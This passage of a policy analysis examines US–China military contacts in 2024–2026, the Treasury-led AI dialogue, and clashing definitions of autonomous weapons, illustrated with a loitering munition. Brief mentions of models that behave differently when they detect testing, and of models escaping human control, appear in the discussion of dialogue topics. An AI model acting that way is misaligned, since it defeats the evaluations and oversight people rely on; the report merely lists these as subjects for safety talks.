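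Contacts increased in 2026, although not at every level. In late May, while the maritime officers were meeting in Hawaii, Hegseth attended the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, but no Chinese minister came. According to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), Beijing sent a retired diplomat and a major general who teaches at its National Defense University. The general, Meng Xiangqing, spoke on a panel about threats to strategic stability and complained that the United States and Russia now had "no treaties, no verification and no dialog". On 23 July the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, received a senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu. Robson, in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, quotes Smith as saying a few days later that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". Smith was describing his own department's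 work to guests at a Chinese embassy reception, so some optimism was to be expected, but the number of meetings that year gives his claim some support.

The table sorts the public accounts by how closely they relate to AI. "Nothing relevant" means that an account does not mention AI, strategic stability or crisis management.

| Date | Meeting | Whose account | Topics it gives | Nearest approach to AI |
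|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January 2024 | 17th policy talks | American | Operational safety, US alliances, Philippine vessels, Ukraine, North Korea, Taiwan | Nothing relevant |
| 16 April 2024 | Austin–Dong call | American | Ukraine, North Korea, operations in the South China Sea, Taiwan | Nothing relevant |
| 14–15 September 2024 | 18th policy talks | American | Remaining contacts for the year, Philippine operations, Chinese support for Russia's arms industry, North Korea, Taiwan | Nothing relevant |
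| 31 October 2025 | Hegseth–Dong meeting | Hegseth's statement the next day | Restarting military channels | Crisis management |
| 15–16 December 2025 | 19th policy talks | American | More military communication, US interests in the region | Strategic stability and crisis management |
| 28–29 May 2026 | Maritime working group, Hawaii | Chinese | Encounters since the 2025 meeting, safety measures | Nothing relevant |
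| 2–3 November 2026 | 4th crisis communication working group | Both | Practical communication measures, additional channels (American); the presidents' consensus, avoiding miscalculation (Chinese) | Crisis management; the Chinese account adds the presidents' phrase "strategic stability" |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Maritime working group and annual meeting, Shanghai | Chinese | Security at sea and in the air, the encounter rules, topics for 2027 | Nothing relevant |

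The marks for the two rounds of 2024 are slightly too low. According to both readouts, Chase said that open lines of communication help keep competition from turning into conflict, which is a general argument for crisis channels. But neither readout mentions a crisis procedure, let alone one that involves software.

American accounts of the talks changed considerably between September 2024 and December 2025. The earlier ones read like a list of grievances. The December readout doesn't mention Taiwan, the Philippines, Russia or North Korea, and is mostly about communication. The new administration may have wanted a calmer relationship and written its readout to match. Or the talks themselves may have become narrower, though Dong's remarks in Malaysia six weeks earlier make it hard to believe that Taiwan was no longer an issue.

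A topic's absence from these summaries is therefore weak evidence that officials did not discuss it. Chase told Defense One that the mid-level talks of 2024 had included discussions of terminology, but neither of that year's policy readouts mentions any. Officials may also have discussed AI without the readouts mentioning it, but if they did, neither government announced any result.

### Two accounts of the November working group

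Newsroom America's version of the American readout says the two sides agreed on the importance of practical communication measures that reduce risk. They also discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis, and ways to communicate quickly and effectively. The Pentagon promised further discussions with the Chinese military on "key defense issues in the coming months", without naming the issues.

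The Chinese version, which defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi gave on 13 November and Xinhua published in both languages, has less practical detail. It describes an in-depth exchange on carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, strengthening communication, and avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but does not mention additional channels. The omission may be a matter of style, since Chinese military statements tend to begin with the leaders' consensus, or it may mean that the Americans proposed new channels and the Chinese had not accepted them. The American text records only that the group discussed them, which fits either explanation.

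Both accounts also omit the more important fact that, less than six weeks earlier, the two governments had agreed to conclude a memorandum on exactly this group's subject.

### The unsigned memorandum

The agreement dates from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. A few days before the visit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying that the two sides had been discussing ways to improve their channels. Xinhua's list of outcomes, published on 26 September, said the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but gave no date.

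There was no public report by early December that the two countries had signed the memorandum. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that negotiations were moving slowly because of divisions within the US administration. The Post's sources said the two sides were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The presidents met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of strategic stability. Global Times' account of the meeting does not mention a memorandum. The two governments could make the memorandum part of the plan, or use the plan as a reason to delay signing a little longer.

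The account of American divisions comes second-hand from anonymous sources, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible. Officials who want a stable relationship with China would want a signed text, while those who think China uses talks to gain time would not. No public source identifies which departments disagree or what they disagree about.

Very little is known about the text beyond its title. Profile indexes its story under direct lines between the two militaries and crisis communication in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, which may be the subjects under negotiation. The "additional channels" in the American readout could be part of the same package. If the text follows the memoranda of 2014, it will be non-binding. The title's pairing of "communication" and "prevention" looks like a compromise between American and Chinese priorities. The negotiators may find it harder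 to agree on what prevention covers, since China's idea of it includes fewer American patrols.

No source indicates that the memorandum will cover AI, and the September list keeps the memorandum and AI separate. This division works well enough when a commercial model goes wrong, but less well when software steers a military drone into a ship, because that is both an AI incident and a military crisis. The two governments have not said publicly which office should send the first message in that case. A sentence in the memorandum could specify the office without any discussion of how the software works.

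### The reported visit by Hegseth

On 6 November Stephen Orlins, who heads the American non-profit National Committee on US–China Relations and does not speak for the Pentagon, told a maritime conference in Sanya by video that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China. The Russian news agency Sputnik, citing the South China Morning Post in *媒体：美防长与印太司令或很快访华* (2026), also reported that it would be the first visit by the top American commander in the Pacific since 2015.

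Hegseth's reported visit to China had not taken place by 26 November, as far as the public record shows. Asked about it by a journalist on 13 November, Chen replied that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels. At the ministry's monthly press conference on 26 November, another journalist asked whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary after the Shenzhen summit. Chen did not say yes or no. He said that the two armed forces maintained regular dialogue and that relations between them were stable overall, according to the transcript *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026) on the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网. The question would make little sense if Hegseth had just been there. Dong was in Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, so he could not have received Hegseth in China during the week of the summit.

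The visit and the memorandum may be connected, though neither government has linked them. A minister's trip is a natural occasion to sign a memorandum, so a delay to one could hold up the other. This is a guess based on how such visits usually work.

### Should these talks take up AI?

The main argument for adding AI to these talks is that the military operates the systems. A naval officer can find out what a naval drone does when it loses contact with its operator, or who answers when another ship calls it on the radio, but the economic officials who lead the AI dialogue cannot answer such questions. The maritime officers already compare real encounters with a written set of rules every year, and uncrewed craft will make up a growing share of those encounters. At the press conference on 26 November, a journalist cited Taiwanese reports of a plan to build 1,320 uncrewed one-way attack boats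 by the end of 2031. Chen said at the same event that the Chinese air force would have a display area for uncrewed operations at the Zhuhai air show in December. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that the two sides need to keep refining their rules. Drones are an obvious place to start, though he did not mention them.

One argument for keeping AI out of these talks is that the existing channels have achieved little so far. The crisis group has met four times in six years. Theatre commanders took almost ten months to arrange a call that two presidents had approved, and fifteen months separated the last two rounds of policy talks. American frustration predates the break of 2022. Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, asking Chinese leaders to rethink their "previous ambivalence" about crisis management. The two sides might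 do better to finish one memorandum about ships and aircraft before taking on AI, where basic terms are still in dispute.

Discussing AI would also bring the trade dispute into the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disagreements that the November summit left open. The military exchanges in 2024 were easy to hold because neither side asked for anything in return. If the agenda included AI, Chinese delegates could reasonably say that they cannot discuss the safety of a technology while Washington restricts the chips it runs on. The Americans would refuse to bargain over chips in a meeting about safety at sea, and the routine review of dangerous manoeuvres might stall along with the AI discussion.

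This objection is persuasive against discussing "AI" in general, but much weaker against discussing specific conduct, such as what signal an uncrewed vessel should give when a warship approaches, or how far away the vessel should stay. The maritime working group could discuss such questions as an extension of the encounter rules, without using the word AI. The officers agreed on topics for 2027 in Shanghai, and uncrewed craft may already be among them, since the published accounts do not list the topics.

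The maritime officers do not run the software that recommends targets or sorts missile warnings, and probably could not describe it to a rival even if their governments allowed them to. The policy talks have a broad enough remit to cover it, and since December 2025 the Americans have been able to raise it under the heading of "strategic stability". But a deputy assistant secretary and a major general who meet for two days, roughly once a year, could do little more than agree to set up another group that includes people who know how the systems work.

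## Who sits across the table and where

To discuss military software in detail, a group would need people who use it, people who know how it works, and someone with the authority to make promises about it. The United States and China each spread these people across their governments, but they divide the jobs differently, so an American official often has no counterpart in Beijing.

### The counterpart problem

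American military orders go from the president through the secretary of defense to the regional commanders. In China, the Central Military Commission commands the forces, and the defence minister, who is outside the chain of command, mostly handles relations with foreign militaries. Earlier ministers sat on the commission, but Dong Jun took office in December 2023 without a seat. If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asks Dong for a change in how Chinese drones behave, Dong has to take the request to people who were not at the meeting.

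A vice-chairman of the commission would be closer to Hegseth in authority, but American officials have rarely met one. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, met Vice-Chairman Zhang Youxia in Beijing in August 2024, and the theatre commanders held their long-delayed call less than two weeks later. This pairing was uneven in the other direction, because Sullivan was a White House adviser with no command. It also did not last, and in January 2026 the Chinese defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang. By then, investigations had reached five of the six senior officers who had served under Xi Jinping on the commission formed in 2022.

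The two countries' regional commands don't match either. US Indo-Pacific Command covers both the waters around Taiwan and the South China Sea, while China assigns the first to its Eastern Theater Command and the second to its Southern Theater Command. If a clash spread from one area to the other, the US commander would need to reach two Chinese commanders.

China's foreign ministry leads most of its diplomacy, including on arms control, but cannot give orders to the military. In Washington, several departments each control part of AI policy. The Pentagon buys and operates military systems, the State Department promotes international rules for them, and the Commerce Department decides which chips China may buy. The White House staff tries to coordinate them, and the Treasury now leads the talks with China. These departments do not always agree. Reuters reports that Treasury Secretary Scott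 Bessent played down differences he had voiced with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips. If Chinese negotiators want those restrictions lifted, Bessent would first have to win agreement within his own government.

### A diplomat at the Pentagon

On 23 July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, hosted Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon. Robson presents the meeting as part of an effort by senior defence officials of both countries to communicate better, but Ma is a career diplomat whose usual American counterpart would be the deputy secretary of state. From 1997 into the 2010s, Colby's predecessors had regular talks with a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff, who could at least speak for the military.

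The following day Colby wrote on X that his department dealt with the Chinese "in a spirit of respect, candor, and realism". He did not list the topics. The two men probably discussed preparations for Xi's state visit to Washington, which was two months away, since such preparations are a large part of a vice foreign minister's work.

Colby and Ma are both senior enough to meet ministers, but each would have had to refer some of the other's questions elsewhere. If Colby had asked what a Chinese uncrewed boat does when it loses contact with its operators, Ma would have had to ask the defence ministry, which would have had to find someone in the navy who knew and was willing to tell a diplomat. An answer might have come weeks later, or never. If Ma had asked about chips, Colby would have sent him to the Commerce Department.

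The meeting could still have been worthwhile. Ma's ministry writes China's positions on nuclear weapons and on AI at the United Nations, and Colby's office shapes American defence strategy, so each could learn how the other side's policy was developing. A diplomat may also get a message to Xi faster than a major general can. But a Chinese diplomat tends to raise issues from across the whole relationship. At a reception for the Chinese military's anniversary five days later, Ambassador Xie Feng set out political terms, listing four "red lines" for Washington. They included China's "development rights", a phrase that Chinese officials also use when they object to American limits on technology. Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, spoke more narrowly, telling the same guests that his department was repairing a "once broken" military channel.

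### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI came out of the November 2023 summit near San Francisco, where Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the technology's risks. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior American official said AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven planned results without years of unofficial talks between outside experts. The official said these experts had made officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend the topic. The former official took part in those talks and had reason to think well of them, but the sequence of events fits the claim.

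The meeting took six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Their ranks were similar, but the two Americans were technology specialists, while Yang was a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States. He could speak with authority about export controls and the state of the relationship, but would have depended on colleagues from other agencies for anything technical.

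No public account records a Chinese officer attending the official talks. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) suggested a month later that future talks might bring in a broader range of agencies, "including defense departments", which implies that they had not taken part. The official talks seem to have lacked the military experience present at unofficial talks in Thailand in the same week, where retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, discussed with Chinese experts how to test military AI.

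The two delegations wanted different things from the Geneva talks. The Americans saw the talks as part of managing competition and presented them as a way to make the world safer. According to the White House, they also raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation wanted to reverse tightening American limits on advanced technology and proposed joint research projects. China-US Focus explains that Washington was unlikely to agree to either, because both could help the Chinese military. Beijing also wanted a stronger role for the United Nations, while Washington was focusing mostly on the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Earlier that month, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had presented a technology strategy built on "digital solidarity" with partners who share American values.

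The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as both governments had expected. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, said the United States wanted to continue the talks and suggested that the two governments compare how they keep advanced AI systems in line with human values. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

Neither government has given a full public explanation. A general freeze in relations cannot be the reason, since the two militaries held policy talks that September and Biden met Xi in November. Chinese officials knew by the summer that a new American president would take office within months, and this may have played a part, but I don't think it was the main reason.

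The more likely obstacle was that China's main request concerned chips, which the American delegation was not there to negotiate, while the topics the Americans raised offered Beijing little that it wanted. That November, the two presidents affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons at their own meeting, without a second round of AI talks to prepare for it.

### AI joins the trade talks

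President Donald Trump and Xi agreed on new AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Concern had risen in both countries after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) found that the governments had announced few details by July. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event in San Francisco that month that the United States should talk to find out what China is doing with AI and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity.

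By September 2026 the Treasury, which already led trade negotiations, had taken over the talks. In May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* had named Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the American negotiators and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the Chinese one. The same three men met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers trade first and AI in a single sentence at the end.

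Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman naming He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads. The agenda also included tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. The ministry said follow-up work would stay within the trade mechanism.

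This arrangement solves part of the counterpart problem, because He Lifeng and Bessent had already met repeatedly and could take a proposal directly to their presidents. Yang, Chhabra and Center had much less access to their presidents in 2024. But neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs any military systems, and no report of the New York talks mentions a defence official. The setting also means AI is discussed alongside China's complaints about chips, which may suit Beijing because it could not get a negotiation on chips in Geneva.

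### Two official texts

The two governments issued separate descriptions of the new dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue". The two passages, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical and share a phrase about exchanging views on "risks and benefits", so officials probably worked from a common draft.

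The choice of name could matter in a military discussion. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers normally reserve the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Software that steers a drone boat or sorts radar returns doesn't fit that definition, so an official could try to keep it off the agenda by taking the American name literally. The Chinese name is broad enough to include such software, although nothing suggests that Beijing chose it for that purpose.

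The two accounts also differ in two smaller ways. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while Beijing wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Beijing promised it "in November".

It was also unclear who would speak for China. On 8 October a Bloomberg journalist asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, advised asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva two years earlier. Its answer suggests that economic officials had taken over the subject, and that the diplomats who had handled the first talks were at least not in charge of the second.

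### The November agenda, and whether anyone met

A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account lists three likely directions: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider discussion in which more countries have a voice. Its examples, faked videos and models escaping human control, are not military.

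Bessent gave the American version in a speech in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as expecting an exchange that would cover "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Testing suits a civilian dialogue because companies build the models and civilian agencies can examine them. Human judgment is a broader subject, which might mean an employee reviewing a loan decision at a bank or an officer approving a target at a headquarters. Bessent did not say which he meant, and the people who could explain the military case work elsewhere.

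After the Shenzhen summit, the Treasury secretary told the public that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, though the defence ministries would have to put this understanding into practice.

The public record does not establish whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Two days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. A Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), records remarks on AI by both men but no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, the caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the planned date.

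Officials might have met in Shenzhen without publicity, since Bessent was there with Trump. The two governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, which fits either possibility, or a postponement. There is no public evidence that a military officer from either country has attended any session of the 2026 dialogue.

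### Four possible venues

The two governments could discuss military AI in at least four places. Delegations change from one meeting to the next, so the table lists the likely participants.

| Venue | Who is in the room | Who is missing | What they could discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI dialogue | Bessent, He Lifeng and economic officials; technology agencies, if invited | Serving officers; people who plan for nuclear war | Tests before release, grades of risk, incidents with commercial models |
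| Defence talks | Pentagon policy officials, Chinese officers responsible for foreign relations; naval and air officers in the maritime talks | AI companies, model testers, officials who control chip exports | How uncrewed craft behave, whom to call after an accident, military terms |
| Nuclear talks | Arms control diplomats and nuclear experts | Companies, trade officials and most drone operators; perhaps the officers who run warning systems | Human control from warning to launch, AI that finds submarines or mobile missiles |
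| Multilateral meetings | Diplomats from many states; at some summits also officers, companies and academics | Anyone with authority over a particular US–China encounter | Shared definitions, general principles, the law of war |

Washington's reasons for using a separate dialogue have changed. The Biden administration wanted to talk about risk without reopening export controls. Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings while American companies keep their lead, and he can do that without discussing how the US military fights. Trump has also resisted new limits on the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his position at the September summit with Xi's call for safeguards.

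China has its own reasons to like this format, which treats the two countries as equals in the technology. The trade mechanism also gives Chinese officials a regular chance to bring up chips. After the September summit, a spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks. In the same Chinese account, Trump mentions "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation. This suggests that Trump, unlike Xi, was speaking largely about business, though the wording is China's.

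American officials who work on military contacts have an interest in using the defence talks because these would include the people who operate the systems. Beijing would be wary of discussing drones there because it objects to American patrols and is reluctant to expose weaknesses.

Nuclear talks would cover the most dangerous uses of AI. China-US Focus recommended in 2024 that China and the United States address AI in their arms control and risk reduction talks. The two countries had held one round of official arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended further talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States still wants to discuss China's growing arsenal, while China wants the United States to cut its larger arsenal first. Both might accept narrow talks on warning software, but China would worry that these were the first step towards counting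 warheads.

Multilateral venues give China what it says it wants most, a larger role for the United Nations. China-US Focus attributes this preference partly to China's wish to keep American companies and the US government from dominating the rules, and partly to the UN's appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. Trump rejects a larger UN role. He opposed global regulation of AI at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

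The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, bring officers, diplomats, companies and academics together outside the UN. For a time they looked like a compromise, and both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. China did not support the Seoul text in 2024, and neither country joined the declaration at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In 2024 China-US Focus noted that Beijing had also declined to sign the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington had drafted and over 50 states had backed. Signing would have meant accepting Washington's text instead of one negotiated at the UN.

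These summits can help other countries agree on principles, but a meeting with dozens of delegations is a poor place for an American admiral to explain what a particular drone does. The rivals would be talking in front of their allies and the countries that buy their weapons. A bilateral meeting is better for working out procedures, and the officers who would use those procedures need to be there.

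The smallest change would be to add a defence official from each side to the existing AI dialogue. The economic officials would keep their access to the presidents, and the defence officials could say whether a promise about human judgment was workable in a military headquarters. One objection is that officers would make everyone more guarded and perhaps spoil a useful conversation about testing commercial models. A separate military subgroup that reported to Bessent and He Lifeng would reduce that problem. But He Lifeng cannot order a general to attend, because the government he serves in does not control the Central Military Commission. Only Xi has authority over both. Xi and Trump could settle who attends when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

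## What the two sides mean by military AI, and how unofficial talks prepare the ground

Even if Trump and Xi send defence officials to the AI dialogue, they may misunderstand each other. An American might ask how many autonomous weapons China has. His Chinese counterpart could honestly answer "none", meaning none of the kind China wants to ban, even though Chinese units operate drones that the Pentagon would count as autonomous. American and Chinese experts have worked on this problem in an unofficial dialogue since 2019. They have published definitions, but their influence on policy is harder to establish.

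### The American terms

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules on autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in weapon systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. It does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed drones or mines. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the rules date from 2012 and were revised in January 2023, and international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

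An article in War on the Rocks points out that these rules do not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Designers must ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The article argues that the judgment that matters comes before deployment, when a person authorises the use of force. After that, the weapon may have to act without communications. Developers must also show that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions, and senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

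Washington's 2023 Political Declaration is broader, covering military AI in general, including software that only advises. Qi Haotian of Peking University summarises it in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The declaration calls for responsible use under international law, with safeguards against unintended bias, accidents and unintended escalation.

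The American terms are not settled either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill the same month that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Chinese officials who study the 2023 wording may therefore be preparing to discuss a text that Washington is about to replace.

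### The Chinese terms

China's broad text is the position paper it submitted in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose expert group discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI. In a passage that Lonergan quotes, it warned of miscalculation, escalation, and damage to mutual trust and the "global strategic balance". It mostly covers relations between states, while the American declaration mostly covers how an armed force should build and use its systems. Qi sees no basic conflict between the two texts, though China wants the United Nations to write the rules.

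The narrower text is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- It carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
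- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China suggested a legal ban on weapons with all five features, modelled on the treaty protocol against blinding lasers. It had offered the same list in 2018, according to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*. Other states also want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that China treats its five features as a package. A weapon that lacks one of them would escape the ban. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, since it could easily attack its owner's troops.

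An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the law of war. Each state would choose its own safeguards, which gives it about as much discretion as the American word "appropriate" does.

Chinese officials also say that military AI must be "controllable". In the 2022 paper, control seems to mean above all that someone can halt the weapon. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts define "controllability" as the ability to understand and manage how a system makes decisions, while "governability" includes the ability to switch it off when it misbehaves. If a Chinese general calls a drone controllable, he may mean that someone can switch it off, but an American may think he is claiming to understand how it chooses targets.

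### One weapon under both sets of definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an officer sends one to a ten-kilometre stretch of coast to look for mobile air-defence radars for forty minutes. The software selects a radar and starts the attack. An operator can call off the attack while the radio link works, but the enemy may jam it.

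| Question | Radio link works | Enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Is it autonomous under the Pentagon's directive? | Yes, with an operator supervising | Yes |
| Does the directive allow it? | Yes, after review and testing, if the officer's judgment was appropriate | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Is it "unacceptable" to China? | No | Probably not; it seeks one type of target and does not learn in flight |
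| Is it "acceptable" to China? | Probably, if its use is lawful | Doubtful; nobody can suspend it |

China's 2022 paper has no clear category for the jammed munition, because its definition depends partly on who can stop the attack. The Pentagon's definition depends on who selects the target, so its classifications do not change when the link fails.

An agreement that used either side's preferred term could therefore mislead the other. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would cover this munition under the American definition but not under the narrow Chinese one. A promise that people can suspend every weapon at any time would rule out the munition in places where an enemy can jam it, and American planners expect to fight without reliable communications in the Pacific.

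The Chinese and American experts define "meaningful human control" differently. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, requires a person to confirm critical steps such as verifying the target, and to confirm again before the strike. The munition would fail this test even with a working link, unless it waited for a person's approval before striking. The American experts require informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An officer who knew the coast well might meet all these requirements before launch. The Chinese definition is stricter, but the Chinese experts say that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China.

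Both governments' weapons definitions also leave out software that could matter more than the munition. China's paper sets aside autonomy outside the "killing chain", such as in reconnaissance drones. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of an autonomous weapon. Without such a change, officials could discuss drones at length without discussing the software that directs them.

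### What each topic would give away

The table lists possible subjects for talks roughly in order of how much a government would have to reveal, though a vague statement of doctrine may reveal less than a precise definition.

| Topic | What officials would explain | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | That people remain responsible and the law of war applies | Almost nothing; both governments have published theirs |
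| Definitions | What counts as autonomous or under control | Which weapons a government wants to keep out of a ban |
| Doctrine | When a system may act alone, and who approves | How forces would behave in a crisis |
| Testing methods | Types of trial, conditions and pass marks | Anything from textbook practice to how well a weapon works |
| Incident data | What failed, when, and how staff contained it | Weaknesses, and how quickly the owner noticed them |
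| System details | Sensors, training data, code and radio links | How to jam, deceive or copy the system |

Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, thinks the two countries should deepen the principles they already share before starting substantive military talks. CNAS (2026) went further, urging Trump before the Beijing summit to move discussions of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, who would soon need to talk about doctrine.

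Officials can also make a topic easier to discuss by choosing carefully what they share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recommends "selective sharing" in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments could start with incidents that are already public. Qi suggests a short template for exchanges during an incident: the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, signs of deception, and steps taken to contain the problem. The sender could fill in every entry without identifying the software.

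### Why testing comes up early

American proposals often start with testing. Bessent wanted the November talks to cover it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, said at the same Brookings event as Chan that technical exchanges could improve safety without committing either side to restraints. He suggested discussing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and closed environments for containing models while people examine them. Each country wants its own systems to work, so neither needs goodwill towards the other to take part. Engineers can also describe a method without naming the system they used it on.

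Qi is more cautious, and mentions limited sharing of testing practices only as something for the future. This is probably because he is writing about armed forces, while Bessent and Sheehan were talking mainly about commercial models, about which companies and universities already publish a great deal.

In a military exchange about the loitering munition, an American officer could begin with the directive's public requirement for realistic trials, which reveals nothing new. To be useful, the conversation would have to cover test conditions, such as whether testers jam the link, set out inflatable decoys or park a civilian lorry beside the radar. A list of these conditions shows what the weapon's owner expects to face and what it has overlooked. Pass marks reveal more, because a rival that knows the tolerated error rate can estimate the weapon's performance. Test failures are the most sensitive,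 because a rival that learns which decoys fooled the software can buy thousands of them.

A first exchange could stop at the conditions or use a fictional weapon. Either approach would avoid most of the secrecy problem, but good advice could still make a rival's weapons more effective.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented unofficial talks are those Brookings and CISS have held since October 2019, with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. They had met 14 times by June 2026, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, who led the American team before 2025, had been undersecretary of defense for policy, the post Elbridge Colby now holds. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team that includes two retired senior colonels from the National Defense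 University, a specialist in military law and an engineer who studies how people work with machines, and also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

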